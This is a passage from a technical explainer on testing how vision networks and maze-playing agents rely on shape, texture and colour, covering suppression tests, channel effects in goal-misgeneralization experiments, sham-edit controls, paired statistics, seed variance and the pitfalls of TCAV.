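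People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1 per cent, and three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network's shape bias was 81 per cent. Both ResNet-50s had the same architecture, so the first one's low score must have come from its training images, not the network's design.

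In this study, people and networks recognised greyscale photographs of the objects about as well as the originals, but the researchers had selected photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so these photographs were probably easy to recognise. In the conflict images, style transfer gives the cat the elephant's grey as well as its wrinkles, so the test sets shape against texture and colour together.

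Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to this protocol:

1. The texture carries other features with it, including colour and pieces of contour.
2. The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so it receives more evidence for the texture's class.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

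Other researchers have found evidence for the first two. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on the conflict images with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy at naming the texture's class was correlated with accuracy on these pure shapes, which suggests that shape information had leaked into the textures.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested the effect of the background by fading it to white in steps. They compared features in triples, much as Ritter and colleagues had done. ResNet-50 chose the shape match in about 2 per cent of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white one. An ordinary vision transformer and CLIP reached 70 to 80 per cent. In some of these trials the outlines of the probe and the shape match coincided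 exactly, and even an untrained ResNet-50 often chose the shape match. But all the models chose shape more than half the time when the researchers put the objects in random places.

The shape match in these trials always came from the same photograph as the probe, so the test was easier than matching two different cats. Tartaglini and colleagues also tried unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures. Shape scores were lower with these, and some models favoured texture when the objects were large. The background explains part of the texture bias in the original test, but the networks still respond strongly to texture in some conditions.

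The effect of the icons is still a guess. Burgert and colleagues gave participants a list of written names, but showed them no conflict images. Kim and colleagues offer evidence for a different explanation of the high human score. They asked 22 people to name both classes in each conflict image, and these people correctly named 78 per cent of the shapes but only 42 per cent of the textures. People may have answered with the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

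Networks also have trouble with these images. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape's class for 4 per cent of the images and the texture's class for 21 per cent. The bias score uses only these answers, so it would be based on about a quarter of the images.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose a suppression test instead. It removes or disrupts one feature and records how much accuracy is lost. They chose 50 photographs in each of 16 categories and made four edited versions of every one:

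- a shuffle on a 3 by 3 grid, to disrupt global shape
- a shuffle on a 6 by 6 grid, to disrupt local shape
- a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, to reduce texture
- a greyscale copy, to remove colour

Each photograph had five versions, counting the original. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of a photograph, so about four people judged each version. The image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants then picked one of the 16 category names or a button marked "not clear". The models classified the same images, and a model's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

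The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the edited images divided by accuracy on the originals. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are convolutional networks designed to need little computation, and ViT is a standard vision transformer.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
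| ResNet50, older training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% | 85.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 92.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

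In every row, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most and removing colour reduced it the least. The older ResNet50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy without colour but only 28 per cent with local shape disrupted. With the same disruption, the modern ResNet50 kept 62 per cent, and CLIP and people both kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture. They think the older networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

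The scoring rule has little effect on these results. When the researchers accepted the model's top answer whatever its probability, the older ResNet50's score for local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent. The choice of photographs may matter more, since a ResNet50 had classified most of them with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62 per cent with texture reduced and 24 per cent with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes, and more than colour in 94 per cent. The model relied unusually heavily on colour for some objects that few people would call colour-diagnostic, including sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots.

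The modern networks may also do better because many of them trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so they had often processed images with straight cuts through them. Burgert and colleagues list the training settings for their 12 networks. With local shape disrupted, the eight listed as trained with CutMix kept between 44 and 76 per cent of their accuracy, while the four trained without it kept between 22 and 42 per cent. The two groups differ in other ways, and the researchers had to piece the settings together from several sources. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the improvement comes from familiarity with cut-up images and not from less reliance on local shape.

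The dispute between Burgert and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues is partly about the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes. One of their textures is a picture of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognises a bottle from the curve of its neck would be using texture under the first definition and local shape under the second.

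### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then applied the test to ResNet50s trained for other fields, with five datasets from each. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so guessing is right more often in some than in others. To allow for this, they used a rescaled score:

relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

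A score of 1 means that the edit did no harm, and 0 means that the network did no better than guessing.

On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape again lowered scores the most. Medical networks depended more on colour. Greyscale lowered their scores substantially on most of the datasets, which include blood cells, skin lesions and stained tissue, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture lowered satellite networks' scores the most, and greyscale lowered them a good deal too. This makes sense for classes such as farmland and housing, which have a typical pattern and colour but no fixed outline. Relying on colour may be legitimate in both fields, since doctors also use colour to diagnose some conditions.

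The differences between fields depend partly on training. The medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When the researchers started from ImageNet weights instead, the satellite networks lost up to 20 per cent less from removing texture or colour and up to 7 per cent more from disrupting shape. Datasets within one field can also differ in ways that an average obscures. Burgert and colleagues report that greyscale had a minor effect on networks pre-trained on ImageNet across five photograph datasets. One of these is the flowers dataset, on which Singh and colleagues' pre-trained ResNet-18 kept only 67 per cent of its accuracy.

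Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Shape, texture and colour overlap, so no edit isolates one of them perfectly, and the edits weaken texture and shape without removing them completely. Shuffling and smoothing add artefacts that may themselves affect a model. Some edits resemble the random changes used to train the pre-trained networks. The people in the study saw each image only briefly and chose from 16 categories, conditions that poorly match everyday vision.

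### Which feature wins and which feature is needed

Conflict and suppression tests can give opposite results for the same model, and both can be right. In an invented example, a network adds up points for each class. Fur gives 3 points to "cat" and 3 to "dog", elephant skin gives 3 to "elephant", and the shape of a cat gives 2 to "cat".

| Image | Cat | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
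| Ordinary cat | 5 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with the texture removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with the shape scrambled | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat or dog |
| Cat's shape with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |

The network follows texture in the conflict image, so it would be classed as texture-biased in a conflict test. Yet removing the texture doesn't reduce its accuracy, while scrambling the shape leaves it guessing between two classes. Although texture has more influence on the total, the network needs shape because fur doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. The result of a conflict test depends on how strongly each feature affects the output, while the result of a suppression test depends on whether the remaining features are enough to find the right class.

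A suppression test can also miss a feature that the model uses, as in the earlier example of red circles, where either feature was enough. Removing both features at once or using a mismatched image would reveal the dependence. Burgert and colleagues removed features in pairs, using networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. For ordinary photographs, colour seems to be unnecessary in most classes and insufficient by itself. It could still determine which of two similar classes the model chooses, which a mismatched image or a recoloured pair would show.

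Two papers from 2026 respond to this work. Kim and colleagues built a test that replaces conflict images with separate images for each feature. These show either the white contours of an object with a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, or rearranged patches of a distinctive texture, such as a cheetah's coat. The score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the right class, so second place scores 1/2. Texture made up 49 per cent of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77 per cent on the older conflict images. Kim and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues that this network does not rely strongly on texture. But they chose the classes and images so that the two features would be about equally recognisable, which makes a result near one half less surprising.

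Kim and colleagues are less satisfied with the suppression test. When they applied it to networks trained by methods meant to increase the use of shape, it usually showed no increase, while their own test showed one every time. This is evidence against the suppression test only if the methods do increase the use of shape, which is one of the things such a test should be able to check.

Jiang and colleagues object that the edits were not equally strong. Their matched comparison, described earlier, suggested that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. However, they had also changed the edits, replacing the bilateral filter with blur and shuffling with distortion. Even without matching, with one fixed setting for each edit, four of their five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet50, for example, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after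 blurring and 72 per cent after distortion. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the new edits. Blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter. Burgert and colleagues found that blur left 66 per cent of the edge structure intact, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter, so some of the damage it does may be to shape.

Both suppression studies rank colour last, but neither matched the colour edit to the others in strength. Jiang and colleagues left greyscale out of their matched comparison and concentrated on edits whose strength they could vary. In their unmatched results, ResNet50 kept 88 per cent of its accuracy in greyscale, but that may be because greyscale is the weaker edit. Testers could fade the colours towards grey in steps, then compare weak shape edits with colour edits that do similar damage.

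## When a colour change alters more than colour

A colour edit can make an object brighter, fainter or impossible to find, and the model may respond to that instead of the new colour. In the clearest example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent was a neural network that received the pixels of the game screen and learned from rewards which moves to make. Colour and shape both identified the goal throughout training.

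The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only route to the gem led through the red line). The researchers concluded that the agent had generalised by colour and not by shape. This conflict test used a single pair of objects, so any other difference between them could have affected the result.

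### Objects that disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the original code and found that the line disappeared from the network's input more often than the gem. The game draws each screen at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the network, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem and the original line were also slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

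To estimate the effect of visibility, suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to the visible one if it can see only one, and picks at random if it can see both or neither. If the objects vanish independently, both are visible in 40 per cent of levels, only the gem in 40, only the line in 10 and neither in 10. The agent then reaches the gem first in 20 + 40 + 0 + 5 = 65 per cent of levels. The observed 89 per cent is well above this, so visibility alone probably doesn't explain the result. However, 65 per cent is a fairer comparison than 50.

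Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game to remove these differences:

- They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, with the red, green and blue values each set to either 0 or 255.
- They made every maze 5 by 5 squares, so that the shapes survived the shrinking.
- They removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- They ended the episode when the agent reached either object.

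Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics card instead of 40 hours, and the researchers trained more than 1,000. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and, here, the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and one moving at random needed 96, so the step count distinguishes an agent heading for the other object from one that is wandering.

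An agent can also touch an object by accident on its way to the other one. To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested an agent in mazes containing a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted an agent that reached an object first in 80 per cent of mazes as fully preferring it. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar baseline, an invisible coin, in another game.

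### How a different colour reversed the result

The first agent trained in the rebuilt game also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So did most of the 100 agents that followed, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer find either object quickly.

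The shapes were the same in all three tests, but a researcher would have concluded that the agents follow colour after testing only the red line, or that many of them follow shape after testing only the green line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek base their proposed explanation on the image's three colour channels. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. During training, an agent could therefore find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and receive the same reward. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

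| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

Suppose an agent that learned to reach a yellow line uses only the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so it goes there and appears to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, but in its channel the green line is identical to the yellow line it learned to reach, so it goes to the line and appears to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel will do the opposite in both tests.

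The channel determines whether the agent can detect the line, but it does not explain why an agent that can detect both objects would choose the line. An agent that responded to any patch of green would reach each object about equally often. Agents that strongly prefer the green line must therefore also respond to its shape, or to something correlated with shape, such as the number of coloured pixels.

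The researchers thought red and green lines might have given such different results because the game's usual background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two sets of results were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

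If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices favour the object visible in the green channel. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56, a correlation of 0.75). This is good support for the channel explanation, but much of the variation remains unexplained. One agent, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

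The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They then gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, both of which appear in the red channel. They expected the agents to go to the line, but the agents split roughly evenly between the two objects. The researchers have no explanation for this result.

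These experiments still show that the agents rely on colour, since changing the line from red to green changed what many of them did. They don't support the broader claim that such agents prefer colour to shape, because the result depends on which colours the tester chooses and which agent the training happens to produce.

### Rare behaviour among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual agents by training 512 on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and testing each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel. Two others did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

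A search through this many results will turn up some odd ones by chance, and the researchers dismiss one case for that reason. But each result comes from 1,000 mazes, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the choice of mazes cannot explain a strong preference. A study with five seeds would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including an agent type that occurs once in 512.

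### Brightness, background and unfamiliar colours

The same problems can arise when a tester recolours photographs. The new colour often changes the object's brightness too, as with the strawberry pixel earlier. A tester can avoid this by choosing a new colour with the same luminance as the old one. The tester can also make a second edit that keeps the original hue and changes only the brightness, by the same amount as the recolouring. If this edit changes the model's output about as much as the recolouring did, brightness may explain the result.

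Matching luminance isn't always enough. The luminance formula weights the three channels according to human vision, but a network can weight them in any way. In the maze, a dimmer green line would still have been missing from the red channel. The tester should also compare the object with its background in each channel separately, before and after the edit.

If recolouring makes an object nearly disappear, it has removed the object's shape as well as its old colour. To find such cases, the tester should look at the image after it is shrunk to the network's input size. The tester can then check whether people, or a separate network trained on greyscale images, can still identify the object.

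Some of this checking can be automated. Ding and colleagues screen edits with a program that measures the colour distance between the two images, the change in how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and structural similarity, an index of how well local patterns match. A colour test could require a large colour distance but high structural similarity inside the object.

Recolouring can also produce unfamiliar objects, such as the blue strawberry. Experimenters can test for this by using several replacement colours: some that appeared in training on objects of the same shape, some that appeared on other classes, and some that never appeared. If only the last group changes the output, unfamiliarity is probably the cause. A measure of whether the network still performs competently, such as the step count in the maze, is also useful. If a network fails on every blue object, its wrong answers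 are weak evidence of how it weighs colour against shape.

### Sham edits

Editing software can leave traces such as blurred edges or altered texture, and the network may respond to these. A sham edit puts the image through the same steps without changing the colour or shape, so any effect it has comes from the editing.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used this kind of control on a large scale. They erased lesions from medical scans by filling the area with plausible tissue, then asked models whether the lesion was there. For the control, they used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the scan and left the lesion alone. Their measure is

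effect = (share of erased images on which the model stops reporting the lesion) − (the same share after the control edit)

A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or responds only to signs of editing. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

The control was necessary because the edits were detectable. A classifier trained to detect them gave a randomly chosen control image a higher score than an unedited one 83 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a model on scans with erased lesions but no control edits. It missed 43 per cent of intact lesions after a control edit made with a tool not used on its training images. Adding control edits to the training images cut this to 16 per cent. Without the control, those missed lesions would have looked like evidence that the model was responding to the lesion's absence.

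The position of a sham edit can also matter. One model missed 20 per cent of intact lesions when the edit formed a ring around the lesion and 13 per cent when the edit was further away, although the interval for the difference ran from 0 to 15 percentage points. A colour test can avoid this problem by placing the sham edit exactly where the real one goes. The tester marks the same object, runs the same editor and asks for the colour the object already has.

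Such an edit may be too gentle, since the editor has less to change. An alternative is to recolour the object and then restore its original colour, but this puts the image through the editor twice and may disturb it more than the real edit. Running both gives a rough range for the effect of the traces that editing leaves. With a simple hue shift that is exactly reversible, the restored image is identical to the original, so there are no traces to control for.

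A sham edit does not show whether the real edit worked. In Gurram and colleagues' study, medical specialists still found the lesion in 16 of the 36 images edited to erase it. The researchers therefore rescored the nine commercial models on the other 20 images, and the models still reported the lesion on 43 per cent of them. With recoloured objects, testers can likewise score only the pairs in which people confirm that the colour changed and the shape did not.

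Results on edited images may also not hold for ordinary ones. Gurram and colleagues' main trained model scored 0.76 on edited images. On pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without, it scored 0.24, the same as before this training. Unedited pairs differ in more than one feature, so they can't replace edited ones, but they are useful for checking claims about everyday use.

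### 120 flips against 30

In an invented example, a tester recolours the objects in 1,000 photographs, makes a sham edit of each photograph, and runs one network on all the images. The predicted class changes in 120 photographs after recolouring and in 30 after the sham edit, giving flip rates of 12 and 3 per cent.

The simplest 95 per cent interval for a proportion p measured on n photographs is

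p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives 10.0 to 14.0 per cent for recolouring and 1.9 to 4.1 per cent for the sham edit. The intervals don't overlap, but they ignore the fact that both edits started from the same photographs. Some photographs are close to the boundary between two classes and may flip after any disturbance. To compare the edits properly, the tester has to record what happened to each photograph under both. Suppose 20 of them flipped both times:

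| | Flips after the sham edit | No flip after the sham edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after recolouring | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| No flip after recolouring | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The McNemar test uses only the photographs on which the two edits gave different results. There are 110 of these. If the edits were equally disruptive, we would expect about 55 to flip only after recolouring and 55 only after the sham edit. The actual numbers are b = 100 and c = 10, so

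z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 90 / √110 = 8.6

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5 per cent of the time by chance, so 8.6 is very strong evidence that recolouring causes more flips. The totals of 120 and 30 alone would only have shown that z was between 7.3, if no photograph flipped both times, and 9.5, if all 30 did.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of this test in 9,595 scenarios. They recommend the version above if slightly too many false alarms are acceptable, or the mid-p version, which never exceeded its intended rate of false alarms. They advise against the traditional "exact" version because it misses too many real differences. On one set of 161 patients, the version above gave a p-value of 0.033 and the exact version gave 0.053, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. In our example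 the choice makes no practical difference.

The size of the effect is more informative than the test. Its interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which gives 9.0 points, with a range from 7.0 to 11.0. This simple interval can be unreliable, as *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) explains, and the Bonett–Price adjustment does better. It adds 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n before the calculation. Here the range is the same to one decimal place, but with 50 photographs it could differ noticeably.

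The tester should therefore report both rates and say that recolouring flips about 9 per cent more photographs than editing alone. These formulas assume 1,000 separate photographs. If the tester had recoloured 100 photographs in ten ways each, the ten versions of a photograph would tend to flip together, so the tester should count photographs rather than versions.

### One network or a training method

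The interval from 7 to 11 points describes one trained network and does not include the variation that retraining could produce. In the maze, agents produced by the same procedure went to different objects, and Ritter and colleagues' copies of Inception also varied in shape bias.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images. They found that networks trained with different seeds can rely on different shortcuts, which accuracy on ordinary images does little to reveal. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy varied, after correcting for the limited number of test images. The standard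 deviation was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.26 on sketches. Recoloured images, like sketches, are unlike the training images, so copies that score alike on ordinary photographs may differ after recolouring.

Adding more photographs does not solve this problem. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets and treats them as a million independent observations, even though they all come from the same run. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari recommends summarising each run as one number and calculating the interval from those numbers.

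For a colour test, that number could be the difference between the two flip rates. Suppose ten copies of the network, each trained with a new seed, give differences of 9, 2, 14, 5, 11, 3, 16, 7, 8 and 5 points. The mean is 8.0 and the standard deviation s is 4.6. With ten copies, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in s:

8.0 ± 2.26 × 4.6 / √10 = 8.0 ± 3.3

The average effect for this training method is therefore between 4.7 and 11.3 points. If the tester had treated the ten sets of 1,000 photographs as 10,000 independent results, the margin would have been about 0.6 points, which is five times too narrow.

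Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, shows why the error is so large. The variance of the average is greater than it would be with independent results by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The groups here are the trained copies. In this example ρ is only about 0.02, but n is 1,000, so the factor is about 20. The 10,000 results contain about as much information on the training method as 500 independent ones would.

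Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of variation in an experiment on two kinds of agent in a small grid world, with 30 seeds for each. Leaving out a term for seeds that find particular images easier than others, the formula adapted to photographs is

variance of the average = (variance between seeds) / (number of seeds) + (variance between results for one seed) / (number of seeds × number of photographs)

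More photographs reduce only the second part. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that it would take 11 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in final success between the agents, and 43 to detect a 5-point difference. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once reduced the 43 only to 36. *The FID Lottery* (2026), which studied a quality score for generated images, similarly found that retraining the generator moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same generator.

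This matters most when a tester compares two training methods using one network from each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds the seed variance of both methods to the usual variance of the difference. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is at least √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points, however many test images there are. An apparent advantage of 1 point could then easily be due to chance. In our example the standard deviation between seeds is 4.6 points, so the standard error would be at least 6.5. If one network showed 6 points less colour reliance than another, that would be weak evidence that its training method reduces colour reliance.

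The tester should also plot each seed's result, because opposite preferences, such as the maze agents' preferences for red and green lines, would cancel out in the average.

The photograph is still the right unit for a claim about one network, such as a model that a hospital already uses. The tester can measure that network precisely without retraining it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that retraining the largest models many times is too expensive. A tester with only one copy can describe that copy's reliance on colour, but cannot attribute it to the architecture or the training method.

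## What correlational probes show, and where they disagree with interventions

Correlational methods use images as they are, which avoids the work of recolouring photographs, checking the edits and making sham edits. They measure how an object's colour is associated with the network's outputs or with its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. Three common methods are the linear probe, the difference in average output between red and green images, and TCAV. All three can give colour a high score even when recolouring the object doesn't change the network's answers.

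### Three methods, step by step

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear probes to read colour, shape and texture from a network's activations. For colour, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run images of known colour through it and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a single linear layer to predict the colour from those activations. It gives each colour a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.
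4. Count how often the colour with the highest score is correct on other images.

The resulting accuracy is the feature's decodability. With seven colours, guessing gives an accuracy of 14.3 per cent. None of these steps uses the network's output, so the accuracy shows what information the layer contains but not what the network does with it.

The difference in averages uses only the outputs:

difference = E[ f(image) | colour = red ] − E[ f(image) | colour = green ]

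The tester sorts the images by colour, averages the network's output for each group and subtracts one average from the other. This is the causal concept effect without the do-operator, because the tester compares existing images instead of changing their colour.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, combines activations and outputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe these steps:

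1. Collect images that show the concept, such as red objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the red side. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each image of a class, such as fire engines, calculate how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along v. This slope is the gradient of the class score multiplied by v.
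5. The TCAV score is the share of those images with a positive slope.

A score of 1 means moving towards "red" would raise the fire-engine score on every image, and 0.5 means it has no consistent influence. Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

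### Why the gradient does not solve the problem

The fourth step calculates how the output would respond to a change inside the network, so it resembles an intervention. The gradient describes this response correctly for a tiny change. But the direction of the change comes from a classifier that learned which activations go with red images, and some of those activations may represent shape.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for green. The score for "horizontal" is three times the first unit, so colour has no effect on it. If 90 per cent of the red bars are horizontal and 90 per cent of the green bars are vertical, the first unit averages 0.8 on red images and −0.8 on green ones. The simplest way to find a colour direction is to subtract the average activations for green from those for red, which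 gives (1.6, 2). The gradient of the score is (3, 0), so the slope is

3 × 1.6 + 0 × 2 = 4.8

The slope is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.0. If both colours had equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, the direction would be (0, 2) and the slope would be zero. A trained classifier has the same problem whenever the colour unit is noisy, because the bar's orientation then helps it predict the colour.

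The score depends only on the sign of the slope, so even a tiny shape component in the direction would produce a score of 1.0 here. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues mention using the size of the slope instead, and Abraham and colleagues did so when they adapted TCAV for text. Using the size would make small errors in the direction less damaging, but the error in this example is large.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect on synthetic images of coloured, patterned shapes. The researchers trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The directions for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated in the first network and were slightly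 similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two directions for the same concept.

Nicolson and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The second network had recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so they thought it unlikely that it used red. This accuracy is good evidence that the network does not need red, but red could still count as extra evidence for a triangle. Painting a striped square red and running the network again would test this.

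Even with balanced examples, TCAV can wrongly indicate that a network uses colour. Suppose one unit responds to redness plus the brightness of the scene, and a second responds only to brightness. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the brightness, so a good colour classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Recolouring an object changes only the first unit, so the true colour direction is (1, 0). If the class score depends only on the second unit and falls as that unit rises, moving along (1, −1) raises the score on every image. TCAV then gives colour a score of 1.0, although the network uses only brightness.

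Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors. They recommend using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which gives the correct direction in the brightness example. They tested this on three datasets in which they could add or remove the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference between averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, although the classifier separated the images better. A more accurate probe can therefore give a worse direction. Their method still mixes colour with shape when the two vary together in the examples, as with the bars.

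TCAV results can also depend on the layer tested. Probes could predict shape with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks. Yet for the class "solid red squares", TCAV measured a positive influence for the concept "cross" at one layer and a negative one at another. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the directions for related concepts are.

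### Bars whose colour goes with their orientation

Goyal and colleagues compared these methods with true effects on images that they could recolour exactly. Each image contains one bar, which is red or green, and the network has to say whether it is horizontal or vertical. When both colours were equally common in both classes, recolouring had no effect on the output, and TCAV also rated colour as unimportant. (The paper gives this TCAV score as zero. On the usual scale, zero would mean that colour lowers the class score on every image.)

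Goyal and colleagues then made 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. It made the same prediction for the red and green versions of a bar, so the causal concept effect was zero. But TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this score, and the example with two units shows how this can happen.

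The training data favoured orientation over colour, because orientation predicted the label on every training image, while colour was wrong on one in ten. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, colour predicted the label better than shape did.

The difference in averages would also have been misleading. Take 100 bars of each orientation and a perfect classifier that outputs 1 for horizontal and 0 for vertical:

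| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (output 1) | 90 | 10 |
| Vertical (output 0) | 10 | 90 |

The average output is 90/100 = 0.9 for red bars and 10/100 = 0.1 for green ones. The difference is 0.8, although colour has no effect on the output. More generally, if a share p of the horizontal bars and a share q of the vertical bars are red, and the classes are equally large, a perfect classifier gives

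difference = p/(p + q) − (1 − p)/(2 − p − q)

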